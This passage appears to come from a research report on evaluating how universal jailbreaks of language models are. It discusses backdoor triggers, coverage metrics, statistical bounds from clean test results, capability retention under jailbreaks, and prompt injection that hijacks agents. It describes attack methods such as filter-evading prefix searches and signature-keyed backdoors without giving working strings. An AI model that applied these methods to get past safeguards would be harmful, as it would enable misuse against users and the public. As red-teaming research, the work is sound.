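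A signature backdoor also defeats the quick test for breadth described earlier, in which a tester retries a successful attack on ten other goals. Each input needs its own signature, so copying the change from one input to another fails. Someone who caught the attacker using the backdoor would see what looked like a narrow per-input attack. The backdoor is actually a universal procedure, but only the holder of the key can run it, and there is no universal string to find.

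### Planted triggers and accidental ones

A developer who trusts its own staff and data may doubt that planted backdoors matter for accidental failures, and backdoors indeed don't show how common such failures are. An attacker picks a trigger that is hard to find and trains the model until the trigger works reliably, while ordinary training has neither aim. We therefore can't estimate how many clean models have a hidden universal trigger from a competition in which the organisers poisoned a quarter of the data.

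But universal triggers also arise without anyone planting them, like the trigger words found by Wallace and colleagues and the suffixes found by Zou and colleagues. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans". In one of their experiments, a model that classified satellite images had a very different error rate on military facilities in images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. The difference was over 14 standard errors, too large to be a fluke even though the researchers had tried many time windows.

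Accidental triggers are probably easier to find than planted ones, because a suffix that is slightly closer to working usually gets a slightly better result, which can guide a search. A model also tends to have many accidental triggers. In the 2023 challenge, GCG kept finding unplanned triggers but not the planted ones. A search that misses a backdoor might therefore still catch most accidental failures. But nobody knows how many accidental triggers are as isolated as a planted one, because the available searches mostly find triggers they can reach through gradual improvement.

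It can be hard to tell a backdoor trigger from an ordinary adversarial suffix. The winning team in the 2024 competition found a trigger that shared no token with the planted one and drew even more harmful replies. It may have activated the backdoor in a different way, or it may have been an ordinary adversarial suffix. The distinction matters to someone investigating sabotage, but a user with harmful intentions could exploit either.

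Planted backdoors are useful for testing red teams. When a red team finds no universal jailbreak in an ordinary model, nobody knows whether one existed. A developer could plant triggers in copies of a model, keep them secret from the red team, and count how many the team recovers. The TrojAI contests suggest including weak triggers as well as strong ones, and Khilar's results suggest having people who know how the red team searches plant some of them.

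## What coverage measures and clean results can show

Most red teams have no planted triggers to count, so they may describe how thorough a test was by reporting its coverage, meaning how much of a defined space it examined, or by reporting that many attempts produced no failure. A coverage figure means little unless the reader knows what the space is made up of, for example types of harm, topics, styles of attack or combinations of techniques.

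### Coverage of harm categories

The simplest measures count types of harm. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses six categories, including data theft and misuse of tools, and counts a category as covered once any prompt scores above a threshold in it:

coverage = (categories with at least one success) / (all categories)

Coverage, measured as the share of harm categories with at least one successful attack, shows when a search has failed throughout a category. But it doesn't distinguish system A, where 90 attacks break one goal each, from system B, where one attack breaks all 90. If the 90 goals include some from every category, both systems score 100%.

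Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, set a higher bar. They combine 14 categories of harm with eight languages, which makes 112 pairs, and have a language model write 10,000 attack prompts for each pair. If x is the number of unique prompts that succeed for a pair, then

coverage = (pairs with x > 1,000) / 112

A prompt counts as unique if its overlap in two-word sequences with every earlier successful prompt is below one third. This rule stops a search from inflating its score with trivial rewording, but it can also have the odd effect of making B look safer than A. Suppose that B's attack is a long template wrapped around a short request. Its 90 successful prompts are then nearly identical, so the filter might keep only one of them, while it could keep all 90 of A's. If B's attack were instead a short suffix on a long request, the filter would keep most of B's prompts,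 and the two systems would look alike.

Hu and colleagues also measure diversity. They take up to 1,000 successful prompts for each pair, use software to group them by meaning, and average the number of groups, or topics, over all the pairs. They note that a search can raise its coverage by relying on one very effective strategy, at the expense of diversity. Low diversity might therefore be a sign of a universal attack, though an unreliable one, because the measure counts topics rather than attack methods. A single template that works on requests about bombs, fraud and poisons may produce three topics, just as three unrelated attacks would. Low diversity can also mean that the attacking model kept writing about the same subject.

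### Filling a grid of risks and attack styles

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, fill a grid with attack prompts, arranged by ten types of risk and ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling. Their program picks a prompt from the grid and a different cell, and a language model rewrites the prompt to suit that cell. A judge compares the target model's replies to the new prompt and the cell's current prompt, and the program keeps the prompt that drew the more harmful reply. After 2,000 rounds against each of two Llama models, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the grid worked.

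That 92% could come from 92 unrelated attacks or from 92 versions of one attack. To make the second less likely, the program discards any rewrite that is too similar to the prompt it came from, which removes about 24% of rewrites. When the researchers switched this filter off, the success rate rose to 99%, but the search tended to reuse its most effective prompts in many cells. The similarity between prompts, measured by shared wording on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

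Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that near-identical prompts are useful for finding a "category-agnostic failure mode", but they filter these prompts out to keep the collection varied, which is sensible for training a model to refuse. For someone looking for universal attacks, though, the discarded prompts are among the best leads. A tester could save them separately and retry each one on every type of risk. *RainbowPlus (2025)*, a successor, preserves more of this evidence by keeping several prompts in each cell instead of one, but it also filters for diversity.

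### Combinations of techniques

Software testers have a similar problem with programs that fail only when several settings have particular values. A t-way covering array is a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any t settings. According to *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components (2018)*, studies of real programs found that combinations of two to four inputs reveal more than 90% of software failures.

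The 21 optional additions in FAR.AI's jailbreak toolkit give about 2.1 million combinations, but eight well-chosen tests can cover every pair of additions in all four ways (both, neither, or either one alone). FAR.AI tested 1,000 random variants. If each addition had a 50% chance of being included, those variants almost certainly covered every combination of four additions, but would have missed about 38% of the combinations of ten.

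That is reassuring only if an attack needs few parts. The 90% figure comes from ordinary software, and jailbreaks that combine many techniques may behave differently. A planted five-token trigger might need all five, so a test that included every combination of four tokens could still miss it.

A covering array can separate A from B if it treats the attack and the goal as two of the settings. Pairing each of 1,000 attacks with each of 100 goals then takes 100,000 tests, the full attack-goal table. If the attacks share parts, covering those parts instead takes fewer tests. For example, pairing each of FAR.AI's 23 core strategies with each of the 72 goals in one domain would take at least 1,656 tests. The results would suggest which strategies work across many goals, but not which complete attacks do.

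A more direct measure is the smallest number of attacks that together account for every broken goal. This number is 90 for system A and one for system B, and none of the coverage measures above gives it.

### What zero failures establish

If every attempt has the same chance p of causing a failure, the probability that n independent attempts cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

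upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in 520 attempts, the number of goals in AdvBench, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. A failure rate of 0.57% would still mean 5,700 failures in every million similar requests.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. The analysis compares two possibilities: that the system has an unacceptable failure rate p_u, or that it has an acceptable rate p_s, which Kaur usually sets at half of p_u. After a clean result, the odds in favour of the unacceptable rate shrink by the likelihood ratio

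Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

If a regulator thinks that failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, 520 clean attempts give a likelihood ratio Λ (higher rate to lower) of 0.073, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result gives a Λ of 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%. When failures are this rare, both systems would often pass the test, so a pass gives the regulator little evidence about which one it has.

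Kaur calculates how many clean attempts different standards of evidence require:

| Standard of evidence | Failure rate of 1% | Failure rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of the unacceptable rate fall by half | 138 | 13,862 |
| A system with this rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 29,956 |
| Odds fall to a tenth | 458 | 46,049 |
| Odds fall to a hundredth | 915 | 92,097 |

The right standard depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds that a model is safe, and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, needs the standard in the last row. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviews has 2,100 items, enough for every row at 1% but for none at 0.01%.

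The tests require this many attempts partly because "acceptable" here means half the unacceptable rate. If it meant no failures, the tests in the three rows about odds would need only half as many attempts. But ruling out a failure that is 100 times rarer would still take about 100 times as many attempts.

A clean result can be useful evidence about how often a model fails. Even a single failure in 520 attempts favours a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because testers would expect two or three failures at 0.5% and about five at 1%. This reasoning applies only to estimating a rate, since one reproducible failure still proves that the model can fail that way.

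### Clean results on old prompts

The bound also covers only prompts like the ones in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. These queries came from ordinary use, so real attacks may resemble the benchmarks more closely than the queries did. But a clean result on one population of prompts puts no limit on failures in another unless there is some reason to think the two are alike.

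In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to refuse 1,200 of the prompts their program had found, then tested it on 300 others from the same search. The prompts' success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, almost a clean result. But when they ran the search again on the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts worked. As with the retrained image network, testing only old attacks greatly overstated the improvement.

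### Why a campaign counts as one trial

If an expert sends 100 prompts and adjusts each one based on the previous replies, the attempts are not independent, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial. A second trial would have to start over, with a different person or random seed and no shared information.

One trial can still carry a lot of information. Let q₁ be the probability that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

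(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Suppose a campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unacceptable model (q₁) and a 10% chance against an acceptable one (q₀). If it finds no successful attack, the odds that the model is unacceptable fall to a ninth of their previous value. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence for a failure rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%. If q₀ is 85%, the odds fall only to two thirds, because the campaign nearly always succeeds whether the model is acceptable or not.

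These probabilities are illustrative, and developers rarely publish real ones. To estimate q₁, they would have to run the campaign on models they know have the weakness, such as copies with planted triggers.

Anthropic's bounty was checked by accident when outside experts found universal jailbreaks of the two-stage filters that participants had missed in 569,000 queries. If every query were an independent trial, the bounty's result would limit the rate of such successes to about five per million queries. But as a search for a universal jailbreak, the bounty was one trial, or at most one per participant.

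### When prompts are related

The prompts in a fixed benchmark may not be independent either, since many are paraphrases or come from the same template. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 520 prompts then carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

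Using 153 in the rule for zero failures raises the upper bound from 0.57% to 1.9%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation, because the design effect measures how much results vary rather than the probability of a clean result. A more careful approach is to give each family its own failure rate and assume that those rates follow a beta distribution. With the same correlation, the bound is then about 1.2%, still about twice the original figure.

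For universal attacks, the correlation could be far higher than 0.1. Suppose each family is one template applied to 25 goals, and a template works on all of them or none. Then ρ is 1, and the 520 prompts amount to about 21 trials, one per template. If none succeeds, up to 13% of all such templates could still work. Counting prompts therefore overstates the evidence most when the failures of interest are universal.

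When a test finds no failures, the tester can't use it to estimate how correlated the trials were, because the results don't vary. The tester has to take an estimate from another test or assume a high correlation. Developers seldom publish anything that would help. In nine safety documents for major models, Kaur found only one harmful-response rate with exact counts of both failures and trials, and no information about how the trials were related.

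### Bounding the share of universal attacks

Testers can put an upper bound on the share of attacks that are universal jailbreaks by counting each attack, rather than each prompt, as a trial. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random variants and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the upper bound is about 0.3% for each model. Because there are more than 100 million possible variants, each model could still have some 300,000 universal jailbreaks. If only one existed, a tester would have to try about 95 million variants to have a 95% chance of finding it.

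This bound needs no correction for similar variants, because similarity doesn't change the chance that a random draw hits one that works. But it assumes the test detects any universal jailbreak it draws, and FAR.AI's judge might pass even a perfect attack only about two times in three. Dividing 0.3% by two thirds raises the bound to 0.45%, or 450,000 variants. Weaker attacks that should pass would fail more often, raising the bound further.

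The bound is also much looser for any single core strategy, because only about 43 variants used each one. Up to 6.7% of the variants built on a given strategy could be universal. The bound applies only to the study's toolkit, its definition of "universal" and the safeguards in place that week, so it doesn't cover adaptive attacks or new techniques.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test with no failures can still contain useful information about how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, calculate the probability p that each prompt draws a particular harmful output, even if the model would nearly always refuse. They then convert it to a score:

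ψ = −log(−log p)

Statistical theory about extreme values suggests a simple pattern among the riskiest prompts:

log(share of prompts with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to estimate how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. For example, the riskiest 1% of prompts might each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the output, and the riskiest 0.1% at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The line then predicts a chance of at least about one in 460 for the riskiest 0.01% and one in 60 for the riskiest 0.001%.

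The researchers tested this on requests for instructions about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, which is useful for an extrapolation this long, but a developer who relied on it would have underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

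The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. It also needs a reliable value of p, which is hard to calculate when a harmful answer can take many forms. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions (2026)* estimates p by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then correcting for how much more likely that version was than the original to give each response. This approach can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful response about 95% of the time.

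Jones and colleagues forecast the risk from single prompts. A tester could try the same idea with breadth, using the ten broadest attacks out of 1,000 to forecast the broadest out of 100,000. This might work for GCG suffixes, which range from narrow to fairly broad. It would fail for system B if the sample missed the one attack that works, because the other 999 have no breadth and can't be used to predict an attack with 90% breadth. A planted trigger that works only when reproduced exactly would be just as hard to forecast.

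### Counting repeated failures

How often the same failure turns up again is another clue. If nearly every failure in a test is a repeat, the test has probably found most of the common kinds, but if nearly every one is new, many more are likely to remain. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, turns this into a formula:

chance that the next trial shows a new kind of failure ≈ f₁ / n

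where f₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once in n trials. If 20 kinds of failure appeared once each in 1,000 sessions, about 2% of further sessions should show a new kind.

The estimate requires independent trials from the same source as future ones. Even then, the guaranteed accuracy is poor for small tests. A formula in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) puts the estimate from 1,000 trials within about 16 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, and the estimate from 100,000 trials within 1.6. Typical errors are probably much smaller, but a developer who needs a guarantee can't rely on that.

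The result also depends on what counts as a kind of failure. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show in *Blind-Spot Mass* that merging categories can lower the unseen share but never raise it. They used motion-sensor and hospital data, but the same would apply to red teaming. If a red team counted every role-play jailbreak as one kind of failure, its search would seem more complete even though it had found nothing more.

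Systems A and B show how much the results depend on what counts as a kind of failure. If each broken goal is a kind, both systems have 90 kinds, so the count doesn't distinguish them. If instead each successful attack is a kind and each attack is one trial, A has 90 kinds that each appeared once in 1,000 trials, so about 9% of further attacks should reveal a new one. B has one such kind, so the estimate is 0.1%. B therefore seems to have fewer undiscovered weaknesses, which may be true, but the estimate doesn't account for how many goals each weakness exposes.

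Related formulas estimate how many kinds of failure remain, rather than how often they will appear. One, from the statistician Anne Chao, also uses f₂, the number of kinds that appeared exactly twice:

unseen kinds ≈ f₁(f₁ − 1) / [2(f₂ + 1)]

With 20 kinds seen once and nine seen twice, the estimate is 19 unseen kinds. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models (2026)* notes that the method tends to underestimate, because it calculates the smallest number of kinds consistent with the sample.

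Another approach estimates the total number of failures by comparing two independent searches. If the first finds n₁ failures, the second finds n₂, and n₁₂ are common to both, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂. Two red teams that found 30 and 20 failures, with ten in common, would estimate a total of 60. Together they have found 40 different failures, so 20 would remain unfound. Biologists use this method to count animals, and *Inferring the size of the causal universe (2018)* mentions that others have applied it to software faults. But two red teams that have read the same papers will tend to find the same jailbreaks. The larger overlap makes the estimated total too low, and a trigger that neither team could guess doesn't affect the estimate.

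### How well these estimates have worked

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied such methods to fuzzing, which finds bugs in software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The method treats each path that an input takes through the software as a species. If nothing has crashed yet, the first crash would also be a new species, so the estimated chance of seeing any new species is an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. In tests on six programs, totaling 8.2 months of fuzzing, the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved over time, even though the fuzzer adapted to what it found. Red teams can't copy this directly, because a language model has no obvious equivalent of a path.

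A developer who checks the Good–Turing estimate every day and stops testing the first day it looks good may just have been lucky. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that remains valid whenever the developer decides to stop.

The method works like a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure has dropped below some level u. A gambler starts with one dollar and, after each session, multiplies it by

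1 + λ(u − Z)

where Z is 1 if the session shows a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. As long as the chance of a new failure is at least u, the gambler can't expect to make money, and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If that happens, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below u. With u at 10% and λ at 1, 32 sessions in a row without a new failure would be enough, but a single new failure would wipe out 90% of the money. The full method therefore spreads the money over many bet sizes and starting times.

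Li and colleagues tested the bound on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents and sorted the failures into 538 kinds. In 97.3% of 1,000 trials, the bound stayed above the true value throughout, and it was closer to that value than two bounds based on Good–Turing. Even the modest assurance that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions, partly because coding agents fail in so many different ways.

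All the sessions in the trials came from the same collection, so the trials don't show what happens when use changes after release. The method can correct for a change only if the developer knows how the new mix of tasks differs from the old one. The method also counts every new failure equally, whether it spoils one file or makes the model comply with any harmful request. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can limit the expected harm from failures that are too rare to detect but could do unlimited damage.

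In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release by having it write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations and measuring how often it misbehaved there. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was "calculator hacking", which they expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations but found in 35.2. They attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product, not to changes in what users asked.

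These forecasts cover known kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary use. Replaying old conversations can show how a new model responds to jailbreaks that people have already tried. But if somebody publishes a new universal jailbreak a week after release, thousands of people could start using it at once, and replaying the old conversations would not have predicted this.

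## Does current practice give universal failures too little weight?

A universal jailbreak that spreads after release could do great harm, but it doesn't follow that testers should spend more of their time looking for one. The case for a change rests on four premises:

1. Serious misuse usually takes many useful answers, so an attack that people can reuse matters more than one that works once.
2. Most published measurements don't show whether people can reuse an attack.
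3. Tests find universal failures less often than their importance warrants.
4. Moving effort towards universal failures would reduce the risk.

All four could hold for biological weapons and fail for an agent that reads email, so each domain needs its own answer.

### Does serious misuse take many answers?

OpenAI's biological safeguards depend on the assumption that somebody making a weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so OpenAI worries less about a single reply getting past one layer of defence. In its draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic similarly reasons that when harm takes several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover them all. People can also teach a reusable technique to others. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members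 to jailbreak AI models for help with troubleshooting weapons and planning attacks.

But sometimes a single output can cause serious harm. Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale sets a minimum rating by combining scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. Raters can go higher because of a single severe output, such as one that reveals a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. An agent can also do all the damage in one action, for example if a hidden instruction on a web page gets it to send a customer database to a stranger.

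Governments also react to narrow attacks. A jailbreak led to export controls on Fable 5 and took the widely used model offline. No government had restricted an AI model in this way before. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Anthropic, the model's developer, described the jailbreak as narrow and non-universal.

Automation might also make reuse unnecessary, since a program that finds a new attack for every request could be about as useful as a universal string. Testers already automate attacks on a large scale. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* describes four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, with hundreds of thousands of attempts.

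On a guarded product, however, every new search gives the provider another chance to detect the attacker. OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that keep probing its safeguards. Suppose that each search has a 20% chance of getting the account banned. An attacker who needs ten searches has about an 11% chance of finishing them on one account. An attacker with a universal string needs only one search, though using the string later may still attract attention. Attackers can open new accounts, so bans add work but don't stop them. No provider monitors an attacker who runs a model with downloadable weights, but both kinds of jailbreak matter less there because the attacker can edit the model to remove its refusals.

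### Do jailbroken answers stay useful?

A reusable attack is of little use if it ruins the model's answers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much answers degraded under 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models. Nineteen were ciphers, and the others used methods such as role play, fake instructions and optimised suffixes. Each was a fixed template or encoding rule, so each would have a single row in the attack-goal table.

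The researchers used harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, and calculated

loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak) / (accuracy without it)

They tried ten ways of asking, including a bare request for the answer and an instruction to decode the text first, both with each jailbreak and without one, and kept the best result in each case. The average loss from jailbreaking was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting.

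| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, plain | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio (biology knowledge) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

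Most of the loss on Opus comes from the cloning questions, and without them the average loss would be 3.5%. These questions are long, and ciphers make them far longer. The median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens. Across the benchmarks, jailbreaks that added more tokens tended to lower scores more (a rank correlation of 0.69). Weaker models often failed to decode the question. On all five benchmarks, Opus 4.6 with a jailbreak scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, without one.

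The average matters less than the result for the attack most likely to work. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters, but Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique from the UK AI Security Institute, does. It searches for strings to put in front of a request. In a test with 25 harmful biology prompts on three guarded models, the filters let through 92% to 100% of the exchanges, though the model itself may have refused in some of them. The strings lowered the models' accuracy by less than 5%, and those that evaded the filters best lowered it no more than the others.

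Small losses add up over a long process. Suppose someone needs ten answers that would all be right without the jailbreak, and the jailbreak independently makes each one wrong with a probability equal to the loss. At Haiku's average loss of 33.1%, all ten would be right about 2% of the time. This rises to 45% at a loss of 7.7%, and to 82% at a loss of 2%, the loss from Boundary Point Jailbreaking on Opus 4.6 at its highest setting.

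Agents may lose much more performance to jailbreaks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues tried nine jailbreaks on 30 biology tasks that required a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training to use tools and direct other agents. The average loss was 40%, ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. Boundary Point Jailbreaking also did badly. The researchers blame text that accompanied the attack and distracted the model from its task. An attacker could probably rewrite that text. The agents also repeatedly stopped using the ciphers, so the 40% may not reflect what a skilled attacker would lose.

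Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make its answers worse. Their evidence supports this well for question answering on strong models, although they tested only one company's models and assumed that results on harmless questions also hold for harmful ones. A broad attack may still work poorly for long agent tasks.

### Do published results show whether people can reuse an attack?

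Results in a small sample from 2026 are mixed. The sample includes the jailbreak and prompt-injection results for GPT-6 Astra, and the sections on cyber safeguards and harmful requests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. The rest come from outside testing: FAR.AI's leaderboard, Gray Swan's hazard tracker, the UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5 and a Cisco test on biological weapons. *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (Digital Watch) describes the institute's test, and *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports Cisco's. The sample has no system card from Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, so it can't show what is normal across the industry.

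| Result | Domain | What it measures | Does it show an attack's breadth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Weapons and cyber | Share of 72 goals each jailbreak achieves | Yes |
| UK institute's test of GPT-5.5 | Cyber | Whether one jailbreak works on all the malicious queries OpenAI supplied | Yes |
| Outside tests of Fable 5.1 | Cyber | Whether testers found a universal jailbreak or only breaks of single tasks | Yes, without a rate |
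| Searches for jailbreaks of Astra | Biology and cyber | Whether new or old jailbreaks succeed and how severe they are | In general terms |
| Fixed jailbreak prompts for Astra | Biology, violence and cyber | Share of prompts refused | No |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Chemical and biological weapons | Chance that one attempt succeeds | No |
| Cisco's test | Biological weapons | Success within five turns, up to 88% | Not in the headline figure |
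| Harmful requests to Fable 5.1 | 16 policy areas | Share of harmless replies | No |
| Prompt injection against Astra | Agents | Share of attacks resisted, and chance of a success in 15 attempts | No |

The four results that address breadth all concern weapons or cyber, and reporting is uneven even in those areas. The Fable 5.1 card has a section on the robustness of its cyber safeguards but no corresponding section for biology, for which Anthropic kept the safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

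What developers publish is an imperfect guide to what they measure. OpenAI's public account of Astra's safeguards summarises an internal report containing details that OpenAI considers too useful to attackers to publish. OpenAI judges a jailbreak's severity first by how much forbidden behaviour it unlocks and then by how much capability the model loses, so the company probably knows more about the breadth of jailbreaks than it publishes.

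A rate per request is also the right measure for some harms. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests in seven languages, without jailbreaks. The model replied harmlessly to 94.67% through the API and to 99.53% on Claude.ai, where the company adds its own safety instructions. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34% through the API, and most of the gap between the two models came from questions about illegal drugs. A teenager who asks one dangerous question about a drug doesn't need a reusable attack, so the chance of a bad reply to a plain request matters most.

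For prompt injection, it matters more whether failures are spread across many attacks or concentrated in a few. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's own tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The remaining 0.21% could mean that every hidden instruction works about once in 476 tries, or that one instruction in 476 works every time. An attacker who put an instruction that always works on a popular web page might hijack every agent that read it. Gray Swan's test of Astra, which used 1,810 selected attacks, has the same limitation. It estimated an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither figure shows whether a few texts caused most of the failures.

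### Do tests find universal failures often enough?

Ordinary testing already favours universal attacks, in proportion to the number of goals each one exposes. If testers try each attack on one goal picked at random, their chance of seeing it work equals its breadth, so they are 90 times as likely to notice an attack with 90% breadth as one with 1% breadth.

Whether this is enough depends on how harm grows with breadth. If every answered request does separate damage, harm is proportional to breadth, and tests detect each attack about as often as they should. But suppose an attacker needs answers to all of ten requests. If the outcomes are independent, an attack with 90% breadth supplies all ten about 35% of the time, while one with 45% breadth does so only 0.03% of the time. The broader attack is about 1,000 times as useful to the attacker, but a single trial is only twice as likely to reveal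 it.

Retesting solves much of this problem. When each attack is tried on ten further goals, the one with 90% breadth succeeds on at least eight in 93% of tests, and the one with 45% breadth does so in about 3%. A tester who doesn't retest may record each attack as one success.

None of this helps with an attack that nobody tries, such as the universal jailbreaks that Anthropic's bounty participants missed and outside experts found. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute took hours to develop a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges and days to extend it to agents working over many turns. At the end of June, Anthropic still said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, so it presumably judged this one to be narrower. Either way, a few specialists can get further in days than many ordinary attempts can.

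Attackers sometimes reveal the jailbreaks they find. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who announced one soon after the model's launch, though Anthropic denied it was real. Developers can quickly test and block a working jailbreak that is posted publicly, but people who want attention are more likely to post one than people who plan to use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also relay Anthropic's warning that, without well-paid ways to report jailbreaks, a malicious finder may sell one on the black market. Public posts are therefore least likely to reveal jailbreaks found by the attackers who matter most.

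The claim that current practice gives universal failures too little weight is weaker for developers who already search for broad attacks. OpenAI prioritizes these attacks in its work on cyber misuse, while also tracking narrow failures that could enable an important step towards severe harm. Anthropic pays bounties for broad attacks. It is hard to judge whether these efforts are large enough, because nobody knows how many universal jailbreaks remain. For prompt injection and most other harms, the published results don't even show how many universal attacks the tests have found.

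### Does a fix stop the mechanism or only the wording?

If a developer can block a universal attack with one repair, that is a reason to look for the attack, even though it may also make the attack seem less worrying than dozens of scattered failures. Blocking system B's one attack restores 90 refusals.

The benefit of fixing one universal attack depends on how many others remain. Suppose a model has k universal attacks, all equally hard to find, and an attacker takes T hours on average to find any particular one. Finding the first then takes T/k hours on average. If k is 3, fixing one attack raises that time from T/3 to T/2, or by 50%. If k is 300, fixing one raises it by only about 0.3%. Fixing individual jailbreaks should therefore help most on systems that have very few. On other systems, the developer needs a fix that removes a whole family of attacks.

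Evidence on whether repairs do this is mixed. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report blocks nearly all uses of the reported technique, but the company gives no figure for other techniques that exploit the same weakness. OpenAI provides better evidence. Before releasing Astra, it retested old jailbreaks against the model and its safeguards and found no material loss of protection. Systematic variations on established attacks also produced no successful exploits on its cyber benchmark, which suggests that the defences block more than the original wording. But Astra had also received new robustness training, so the result can't be credited to the individual fixes. Some variations may also have drawn out help that fell short of a working exploit.

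New searches still found other ways to get help with exploits, so, as in the earlier experiments with retrained models, resistance to known attacks did not guarantee resistance to new ones. One run of Boundary Point Jailbreaking gave Zhu and colleagues 135 different strings, so blocking a few of them would achieve little.

Google and its critics disagree about how much a report of a single jailbreak can help. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google prefers reports made inside its products to a disclosure programme partly because it thinks such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The evidence from Astra somewhat supports their position, but it doesn't show how large such a class is or how long the protection lasts.

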